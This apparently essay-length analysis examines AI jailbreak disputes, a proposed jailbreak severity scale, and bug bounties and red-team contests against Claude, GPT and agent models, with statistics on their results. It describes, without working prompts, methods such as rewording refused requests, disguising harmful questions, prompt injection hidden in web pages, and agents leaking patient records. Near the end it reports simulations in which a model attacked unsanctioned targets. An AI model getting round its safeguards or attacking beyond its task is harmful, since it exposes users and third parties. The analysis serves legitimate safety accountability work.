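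Both sides' sources are anonymous, so there is no way to settle who was rude to whom. But a company could resist withdrawing a model and still be willing to repair it. Anthropic built a repair within three weeks, but its best models were banned at the time, so the repair is poor evidence of what it would have done without the ban. The company probably knew about the technique before the order came, regardless of what officials left out of their call, because Moussouris wrote that nobody expected export controls when Anthropic sent her the paper.

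The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. This is hard to reconcile with the other reasons, because it would be a reason to hold back any model with these abilities, jailbroken or not.

Anthropic's main reply was that Fable 5 had given the researchers nothing an attacker couldn't have gotten elsewhere. The company ran the report's examples on other models and found that many weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's single exploit demonstration.

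This is good evidence about the examples but weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers worked with flaws they already knew about or had planted. If those flaws were easy enough for every model to find, we can't learn from them whether the same request would have led Fable 5 to a flaw that only it could find. Anthropic says the technique didn't enable this, but it gave no results for harder code.

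The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic by its own standards. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. It classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk. The classifiers are supposed to block exploit development, and they also block much of the low-risk work as part of the safety margin. Most of the Amazon report seems to belong in the first two groups, but the demonstration seems to belong in the third. Anthropic nonetheless called the whole episode routine defensive work. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, little harm was done, but a safeguard still seems to have failed to block something it was meant to block.

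The day after the order, Moussouris posted on X, "I've seen the paper. It's not a jailbreak." Defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thought this was the most valuable thing a model can do for them. She added that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defense.

She was less categorical in her remarks to TechCrunch, carried in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*. There she called the method "a guardrail bypass technique" and said that other models often don't need one because they answer the direct request. Her two statements are compatible if a jailbreak has to be dangerous. In the broad sense of the word, though, this was a jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused a request and the researchers got around the refusal by rewording the request. Her real objection is that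 Fable 5 should never have refused, which is a good criticism of where Anthropic drew the line but doesn't change the fact that the researchers got past it.

Moussouris's account calls for some caution because it is the only outside account of the report that the public has, and Anthropic, the company under suspicion, chose her as its reviewer. But she told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison quotes, that the company was not paying her, and she sits on an advisory committee of the department that issued the order. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that bringing her in may have helped to provoke the controls. Her politics have no bearing on what the researchers typed.

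### The security industry's objection

On June 14, Stamos and other security specialists published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 by June 16, according to the Axios article *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Signers included the chief executive of Sophos, a co-founder of Veracode, the computer scientist Paul Vixie and Moussouris.

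They argued that Anthropic's Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that several other models could perform the code review in question. Some of those models are Chinese and open for anyone to download, so an American order can't stop attackers from using them. Stamos also told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and tell it to find all the security bugs, and that Amazon wasn't claiming that anyone could.

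Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signers had not read the paper. She took this as a sign of how much the models matter to them, since they were staking their reputations on the view that nothing in the paper could justify the ban. Their certainty is odd because they were relying on Anthropic and Moussouris for what the Amazon researchers had unlocked, although they could judge from their own work whether GPT-5.5 is good at reviewing code.

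SC Media found two industry critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who like the signers opposed the government's order, complained that some of them had earlier described Mythos as a threat and were now playing down what it could do. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself. He pointed out that most defenders would lack access to Mythos even without the ban, because Anthropic restricts it to Glasswing partners.

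Anthropic's own objection was to the standard. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release anything. This is a strong argument. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that testers kept finding narrow jailbreaks even in the January 2026 trial in which Anthropic's classifiers first withstood universal ones. In June, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

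Figures from 0DIN, a network that collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, make the choice of target look even stranger. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The same testing found 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7, yet the order left both Opus models on sale. The existence of a jailbreak therefore cannot have been the government's only criterion. The counts don't show that the government had its priorities backwards, though, because a jailbreak of a weaker model gives an attacker less.

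Later evidence also suggests that Fable 5 was better defended than some of its rivals. In July the research organization FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions, trying to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it cost less than $300 to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5's classifiers by then, so we can't infer from this result exactly how the June version would have done.

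### A severe consequence, decided in private

Amazon's finding reached the White House by several routes, including a phone call from its chief executive, Andy Jassy. Pliny had announced a separate jailbreak of Fable 5 two days before the order, and 0DIN had its 11, but neither is known to have influenced the government. Amazon's researchers evidently wrote up their evidence carefully, which may explain some of the difference, but a hobbyist with an equally careful report could not have had Jassy call on their behalf.

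In Bovens's terms, Anthropic for once faced a forum with real power over it. Unlike a newspaper or a Discord server, the Commerce Department could both demand an explanation and impose a penalty. But most of the explanation came after the penalty. Anthropic says that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Customers lost the model for more than two weeks and could read neither the order nor the report. Just Security observed that people were already wondering whether the administration was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had declared the company a supply chain risk in February. Publishing the reasons would have been the easiest way to answer that suspicion.

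One result was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, Fable 5 may still give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Moussouris was therefore wrong if she meant that nobody could block the technique. She was more accurate about the drawbacks, since Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though it has not said how many more.

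The 99% figure comes from Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says government testers verified it, but Anthropic says in its post only that the testers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

This jailbreak report led to a bigger response from the company than any other on record. It is much harder to judge whether that response did any good. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the government's pressure mainly made a useful product worse at harmless work. The administration's position implies that the public narrowly escaped a danger, but nobody has shown the public evidence of it.

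The shutdown may also discourage future reports. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might now keep more models to themselves and be less inclined to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government. A company that fears a ban over a minor finding also has less reason to welcome outsiders who look for flaws.

### Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks

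When the controls ended, Anthropic argued that the episode had shown that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to step in. It had begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has given software flaws a severity score from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades.

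Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. It covers only cybersecurity and has five levels: None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer places a jailbreak on the scale by rating it on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output speeds up even experts considerably |
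| Breadth | On how many different offensive tasks does it work? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort lies between knowing the technique and running an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

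The scorer rates capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, or "Informational", however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Capability gain means uplift, judged by how valuable the output is to someone who knows about hacking. If the model produces many answers and it takes an expert to pick out the few that work, the score is lower because the attacker is still supplying the expertise.

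Ease of weaponization concerns a different skill, which is how good the attacker has to be at using a language model. A jailbreak that is hard to perform can still produce something that would impress a professional hacker, and an easy one can produce something that wouldn't.

If capability gain is above zero, the scorer adds up the four ratings and converts the total into a provisional level. The scorer may then raise that level but never lower it. Reasons for raising it include an especially dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with others.

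Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. Suppose someone at the time had jailbroken an AI model and gotten it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been large, so the scorer would have gone on to score the other axes. If the technique could find only Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, lowering its total. But one of the reasons Anthropic gives for raising a level is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software, so the scorer could have raised the level to make up for the low breadth score.

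Suppose instead that someone jailbreaks a model today and uses it to find Log4Shell. The flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing. Scoring stops at the first axis, and the result is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but attackers' other tools have improved.

By this reasoning, the Amazon report would probably also be rated CJS-0, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in it. An official who believed that the technique opened up the full abilities of Mythos would have started near the top of the first axis. The scale would have narrowed the June argument to a testable question, namely what the jailbroken Fable 5 could do that GPT-5.5 couldn't, but it would not have settled the argument.

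A shared scale could also help independent jailbreakers. At present, someone who posts a jailbreak is accused of hype if the output is harmless, and the company can decide afterwards what counts as a "true" jailbreak. With published criteria, a jailbreaker could say that a finding is broad and easy but gives little uplift, and a company that disagreed would have to say on which axis.

### Who decides the score

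Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds to a jailbreak, so it will be grading attacks on its own product. Researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a new program on the bug bounty platform HackerOne, and anyone can email comments on the framework. But the draft framework provides for no outside scorer and no appeal, so a researcher who thinks a jailbreak rated CJS-1 should have been rated CJS-3 can only take the complaint to the press.

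The rule against lowering a score stops Anthropic from adding up the numbers and then choosing a milder verdict. But most of the judgment comes earlier. Whoever rates capability gain also chooses the tools for comparison and runs the tests, and a zero on that rating ends the assessment before the rule can apply. A company could arrive at a zero without cheating, by testing the jailbreak only on easy examples and finding that other models can handle them too.

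Measuring a jailbreak's danger against the other tools on the market means that a developer's score improves when its competitors are careless. If several models share a weakness, each company can point to the others and report a capability gain of zero, though an attacker can use any of them. FAR.AI's cheap results against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that this could happen. Anthropic would presumably answer that fixing a weakness in one model does little good while other models still have it. That is a reasonable way to decide what to repair first. But the score is nearly useless for judging whether the company's safeguards did what it said they would, because a jailbreak can score CJS-0 and still prove that a model does something its developer promised it wouldn't.

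The fourth axis, discoverability, also affects the people who report jailbreaks. A technique scores zero if a trusted researcher keeps it secret and gets the highest score if somebody posts it online. This is a reasonable way to describe the risk, but if scores determine how fast a company acts, a researcher who does what most companies ask and keeps the technique secret may wait longer for a fix than one who publishes it.

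Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, broadly welcomes the scale but warns that people may expect too much of it. CVSS rates a flaw without accounting for whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected computer does. US agencies set their repair deadlines by CVSS for years, until the government's cybersecurity agency switched to a policy that considers such factors. The newsletter expects the same problem with jailbreaks, because one that works on a customer service chatbot is much less serious than the same one on a model that can operate a company's servers.

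The newsletter also questions whether people will trust a scale that belongs to the companies whose models it rates. It favors moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so not a neutral judge. The project also includes people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but alongside government agencies, a bank and a university.

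So far the work has stayed within the industry. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum is an association of AI developers, so more companies now help write the rules, but they are still writing them for attacks on their own models.

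## Bug bounties, paid challenges and open competitions

In a jailbreak bounty, a company has to decide beforehand what counts as a jailbreak. It names the answers its model must not give, lets outsiders try to get them, and pays those who succeed. The people who posted jailbreaks of Grok and Fable 5 attacked without an invitation, and the companies could decide afterwards what counted as a real jailbreak. Bounties have produced some of the most careful measurements of how well safeguards hold up, but the company usually writes the rules, picks the testers and chooses what to publish.

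### How a jailbreak bounty works

Most bug bounties pay for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' data. Anthropic runs one on the platform HackerOne to protect its systems and user data, and OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty in November 2026. We can learn little about jailbreaks from these programs, because getting a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't require breaking into a system.

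A jailbreak bounty must also define success, since participants have no stolen file to show as proof. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty*, which announced an early invite-only program, defined a jailbreak as universal if it could get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Later bounties kept that design. Participants try to make the guarded model answer the questions, then submit its answers. A grader, often another AI model, decides whether each answer is detailed enough to be harmful, and the prize usually depends on how many answers pass.

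Some programs are open to anyone, while others screen applicants. Many require confidentiality, and participants who follow the rules may get some legal protection. The questions are nearly always about cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so bounties test companies' strongest defenses.

### Anthropic's closed bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first well-documented example, Anthropic's 2024 test of a prototype of the classifiers that now guard Claude. About 800 people applied. An older Claude model scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all of them high scorers. The researchers counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

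Participants had two months to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To define a harmful answer, the researchers put each question to a version of the model without safeguards and made a checklist of the key information in its answers. A grading model compared each submission with the checklist. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's answers did on average. The top prize was $15,000. Anthropic told participants how the defense was built, and for most of the program they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

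None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five passing answers. The most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a programming error. The classifier had triggered, but the software kept sending text to the user for a while after that. Anthropic did not count this against the classifier, which is fair when testing only the classifier. But customers care about the whole system, and a product with the same error would have leaked the same text.

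The prototype was also unusable as a product, since it would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that blocks that much has a big advantage against attackers. Anthropic then built a much less strict version, but the bounty's participants never attacked it, and the paper's evidence for its strength comes from automated tests.

The grader was easier to beat than the classifiers. The highest-scoring participants mostly made their questions sound harmless, or got very long answers that happened to cover many items on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues looked at some of these answers and judged them much less useful to a weapon maker than the scores suggested, so the scores probably overstate how much dangerous information got out.

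But the prizes may have been too small to draw out the best attacks. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, and the researchers' central estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours, so they earned about $20 an hour on average. (The "over 3,000" hours in the paper's summary comes from the low end of the estimate, which relies partly on what participants reported.) Anyone who could get half the detail of an unguarded model had already earned the money and had little reason to look for the rest. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with a bigger incentive.

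### The public demo

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone who visited its website try to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by the classifiers, in a game with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count includes only people who got past the first question.

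Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic ruled that one of them, a team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. It called a second jailbreak borderline, partly because the participant had to feed the model pieces of the final answer. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but in ways that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal.

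Anthropic didn't announce prizes until the third day, when it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid $55,000 in total because it also rewarded the two participants who had qualified for neither prize.

The automated grader made some mistakes here too. It was a Claude model, and it declined to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question, presumably because they contained prohibited chemistry. Anthropic estimated that running the grader again would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the two participants who had stopped one level short of the end.

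The demo was in some ways easier to break than a real product would be. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also didn't change the classifiers during the week, but in a real product it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. However, a real attacker could keep trying after seven days, and all four successes came at the end of the week.

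### What "nobody succeeded" means

The open crowd's success within a week isn't directly comparable with the invited testers' failure over two months, because the questions were different and the closed bounty's prototype was unusually strict. The two results are also closer than they seem, because a success rate well above zero can still produce a count of zero.

Suppose that *n* testers work independently and each has the same probability *p* of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible success rate to be the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

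With 183 testers, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/183, or 1.6%. The bounty's result is therefore consistent with as many as 164 successes if 10,000 similar testers attacked the same system.

In the public demo, one of the 339 participants (0.3%) had a universal jailbreak and four (1.2%) passed every level. Both rates are below the upper bound from the closed bounty. If the true rate in the closed bounty had been 0.3%, there would still have been a 58% chance that all 183 testers failed. Anthropic could therefore have run the same test twice on the same system and reported "no universal jailbreak" the first time and "one universal jailbreak" the second.

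Real testers don't fit the assumptions very well. Their skill varies enormously, so the result depends heavily on whether the few people who could break the system signed up. Their effort varies too, but someone who sent 15 queries and someone who worked for two months each count as one active participant. The calculation also applies only to people like those who took part, so it doesn't cover anyone who failed the screening or wouldn't accept the terms.

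Some differences between the challenge and real misuse favor the company. The average person who wants to make a nerve agent is probably a worse jailbreaker than the people Anthropic selected, and gets no feedback from a grader.

A bigger problem is that jailbreakers' results aren't independent, because they share what they find. Once one person posts a working technique, others can use it without any skill at jailbreaking. The risk to a public model therefore depends on the chance that anyone succeeds. Even if only one tester in 2,000 could succeed, 10,000 independent testers would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time.

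### The classifiers of 2026

Anthropic kept running bounties as it improved the classifiers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four versions of the defense, with top prizes between $25,000 and $35,000. Participants again had eight questions about weapons. The researchers classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to at least six questions, and reported separately whether any attack got passing answers to all eight.

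| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that passed all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check on question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal calculations | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

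Results for the third version depended heavily on who was testing. Bounty hunters made more than half a million attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, although it took them substantial effort and automated tools.

The final version's zero comes from the smallest number of attempts in the table. Participants had found four universal jailbreaks of the oldest version in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect about one in the final version's 198,000 attempts, and none about a third of the time. The bounty alone is therefore weak evidence that the final version is better at stopping universal jailbreaks. It probably is better, since the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities also fell, and Anthropic had meanwhile made its bounties a harder test by giving participants sample questions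 and shifting the money toward universal attacks. But the final version's high-risk rate is based on a single vulnerability, so one more would have doubled it.

Time is in some ways a more informative measure. Participants reported needing an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest version, and 100 hours to find the only one that worked on the second. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find, which is time a professional could put in within a week.

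The same paper uses two definitions of "universal". Another footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a subject. The vulnerability in the final version worked on at least six of the eight questions, yet the paper reports no universal jailbreak because it required all eight for that result. There is a case for the stricter count, because someone following a long recipe may be stuck if one step is missing. But a reader who applied the footnote's definition to the result in the summary would wrongly conclude that no jailbreak worked on a majority of the questions.

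### The bounty for Fable 5

Before it released Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bounty with Gray Swan, a company that organizes red-teaming contests. The tasks involved hacking, such as exploiting a flaw or creating ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attempt would suggest that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the ability.

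The public contest, in which people attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, had received about 100,000 attempts by June 5, 2026, four days before the launch. Two succeeded, each on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones and also had legitimate uses. The private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. By the 3/*n* rule, the success rate per submission could still have been as high as 0.15%. At that rate, someone who made another 2,000 tries would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The true limit is even less certain, because many submissions presumably came from the same people trying variations on the same idea.

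Participants also worked under restrictions that a real attacker could avoid. They had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks much, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifier blocked them. Anthropic's own automated attacker could do so, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks. Many of those tasks were simple, and Anthropic doesn't think the result indicates a serious weakness. The company listed the bounty's restrictions in its *System Card*, but the short version that the press repeated omitted them.

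Anthropic then began paying participants in the private contest by the hour, because the task was so difficult and it wanted to keep them engaged. Prizes generally attract less effort as a safeguard improves, because people are less likely to win and will spend their time elsewhere. A long period without a winner could therefore mean that the safeguard is strong or that few skilled people are still trying, and the number of attempts only roughly indicates which.

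Attackers can also keep trying after a prize contest ends. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks called safeguards like Fable's "speed bumps rather than barricades". He expected the most dangerous attackers, who have time and money, to keep testing until they find a way in.

Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for Fable 5 after the model returned in July. Anthropic did not name any prizes when it announced the program, but testers can check in advance what should count by consulting its published list of what the classifiers are supposed to block. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt does not count, so the alleged prompt that Pliny posted in June would not have earned a reward.

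Anthropic has also changed how it summarizes its evidence. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the company said at the front of its report that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the highest level on the company's draft scale, so the statement would be true even if testers had found jailbreaks one level below.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of similar bounties on biology, some of which also covered chemistry. The first two were *Bio bug bounty*, for the ChatGPT agent (a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web), and *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* followed in April 2026. In July the company replaced these separate rounds with a permanent private program, which it announced in *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

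| What participants attack | Questions | Top prize | Prize for using several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
| GPT-5.6 and later models | Number not announced | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |

To win the top prize in the first three rounds, a participant had to find one prompt that worked on every question from a fresh chat. Starting with the GPT-5 round, the prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation. This is more than a real attacker needs, since a patient one could get five answers just as well with five different prompts. The first two rounds offered a $10,000 prize for succeeding with multiple prompts. In the 2026 rounds, this became one of the partial wins that OpenAI may choose to reward.

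A bounty's choice of product matters as much as its questions. The 2025 bounty covered GPT-5 but not GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT uses as a substitute and which complied with about half of NBC News' dangerous requests. Even a flawless result would therefore have been a poor guide to what free ChatGPT users could get. Likewise, a result for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may not hold for other products that use the same model with different filters.

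OpenAI announced the permanent program without saying how many people had taken part in the earlier rounds, how many questions the best of them got through, or whether anybody won the $25,000. The company may have doubled the prize because nobody had won and it wanted people to try harder, or because a more capable model made a jailbreak more worrying. Applicants have to sign a nondisclosure agreement, so participants probably can't publish the missing results themselves. OpenAI also mentions separate safety and security bounties in the announcement, but gives no results for those either.

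Anthropic's reports have many weaknesses, but nearly all of this section's criticisms of them are based on numbers and footnotes that Anthropic itself published. OpenAI's biology bounties are harder to criticize only because there is little to examine.

### Competitions run by third parties

Outside organizations run contests too, often with the companies' help. At the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The organizers published the results without revealing which model each result came from. Researchers could learn what kinds of failure were common, but customers couldn't use the results to challenge a particular company. The rival companies may well have refused to take part without this anonymity.

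The 2024 event had one named target, OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The 495 participants could win money by showing that the model's documentation needed a correction or an addition, for instance because the model behaved worse than a reader would expect. A panel from OLMo's own safety program judged the reports. This design suits accountability unusually well because participants tested the developer's statements about its model, and successful reports led to changes in the documentation. But the developer had volunteered, and OLMo was never a leading commercial product.

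Gray Swan's contests are much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one on the company's Arena platform, in which people competed for money by trying to make AI agents break their rules. An agent is a model that can use tools and take actions for a user. In one example, an attacker got a medical assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

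That is a success rate of only about 3%, but the average understates the risk because it includes many attacks that work poorly, and an attacker can copy the ones that work well. When the researchers collected the most effective attacks and tried them again, nearly every agent broke most of its rules within 10 to 100 tries.

Gray Swan uses successful attacks in public leaderboards and in benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can use to compare models, so a contest can produce results for named models long after it ends. Anthropic reported in the *System Card* for Fable 5 that the underlying model, Mythos 5, had the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks, though companies are more likely to mention such results when they are good.

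In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest competition so far. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. Participants attacked agents indirectly, by hiding instructions in web pages or forum posts that the agents would read while doing something else. Gray Swan published new scenarios each week until early November.

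Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to jailbreak models, because the models are harder to break and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. In the first Arena contest, in September 2024, participants broke some open Chinese models within minutes, and clever ones could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Arena's Discord channel still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said the number would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested.

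If the number of capable testers falls while the models become more powerful, the remaining testers will increasingly be professionals, and the companies are their obvious employers. This makes it harder to rely on hobbyists as a check on those companies. Gray Swan is trying to slow this shift with beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks a student without a technical background could still become competent fairly quickly. However, the best performers may be invited to work on Gray Swan's paid engagements, so the public contests can also move people into private testing.

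Gray Swan depends on the companies whose models it tests. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and runs private arenas for them in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. Because its contest sponsors are also its customers, it has less freedom than a newspaper to publish an embarrassing result. This doesn't mean that it rigs its contests, and a reputation for easy tests would soon hurt its business.

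0DIN, which counted the 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5, runs its own bounty program and tries old techniques on new models from many companies. Hall argues that this growing catalog is a better measure of a model's resilience than any one jailbreak that makes the news. This is sensible, and 0DIN publishes counts by named model. Hall also writes, "The door keeps closing. It just never latches," but 0DIN has a commercial reason to emphasize that jailbreaks never stop working.

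### Confidentiality and open data

Pliny refused to join Anthropic's challenge unless the company opened the data. Sharma and colleagues name one of Pliny's jailbreaks as an example of the universal kind their classifiers were meant to stop, and they took it as a good sign that no successful attack in the closed bounty relied on that jailbreak. They could make that comparison because Pliny had published the technique for anyone to use.

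There is a good argument for Pliny's condition. A contest produces thousands of valuable attacks. Anthropic said it wanted the demo partly to gather data and make the classifiers more robust, and Cunningham and colleagues later used about 7,000 exchanges from human testers to compare designs. If only the company has the data, the public gets a safer Claude, but researchers elsewhere can't use the attacks to test other models, which may have the same weaknesses and worse defenses. Outsiders also can't check whether the company graded the attempts correctly. Most participants are unpaid, because only the successful ones receive prizes.

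The companies also have good reasons for secrecy. A working jailbreak of a classifier for biological weapons is useful to the people the classifier is meant to stop, and the weakness can take time to fix. The grader's checklists are sensitive even without a jailbreak, because they list the key facts in a harmful answer. Publishing every failed attempt may also help attackers learn which approaches to abandon. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for security reasons.

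These reasons support keeping prompts, answers and checklists private, at least until a repair is ready, but not hiding how many people took part, how far the best of them got or whether anyone won. Anthropic has published such numbers, and even its own grading mistakes, without revealing anything dangerous. A nondisclosure agreement that also covers the result makes an outside tester more like a temporary contractor. If the company later described the outcome misleadingly, the testers would be best placed to object but would have agreed not to.

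If Anthropic had met Pliny's condition of full openness, other people could have regraded the attempts and looked for patterns, but the company would still have chosen the questions. A third party could hold the full data, check the grading and publish a summary after the companies had fixed the flaws. It would need an income that didn't depend on those companies, which Gray Swan doesn't have.

The confidentiality terms also affect who takes part. People who distrust AI companies, or who think all attack data should be public, are the most likely to refuse. They also have the strongest motive to prove a company wrong, and Pliny's record suggests that some of them are very good at it. A bounty without them may be easier to run, but its result is a weaker guide to what will happen when the model is released and people can attack it without accepting such terms.

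The bounties' narrow choice of subjects is harder to defend on security grounds. Companies make promises about many things besides weapons and hacking, including political neutrality and the treatment of users in distress. None of the bounties described here would have paid the person who found the instruction in Grok's system prompt that protected Elon Musk, and Anthropic's program explicitly excludes extracting system prompts. The public still depends on uninvited testers to check promises of this kind.

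## What official and contracted evaluators can see that outsiders cannot

Companies give some testers much more access than the public gets. Government institutes examine leading models, often before release, and a few nonprofits do the same by agreement with the developers. These testers can learn things about safeguards that prompting alone would not reveal. But they depend on the company's consent, and the company often has a say in what they publish.

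### What access adds

A company can give testers a version of the model with some of its safeguards switched off. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it with its cybersecurity classifiers off to see whether the model, told only to complete a hacking exercise, would attack off-limits targets. With the classifiers on, a low number of attacks might have meant only that the classifiers had blocked the attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in fully simulated scenarios, the model attacked such targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

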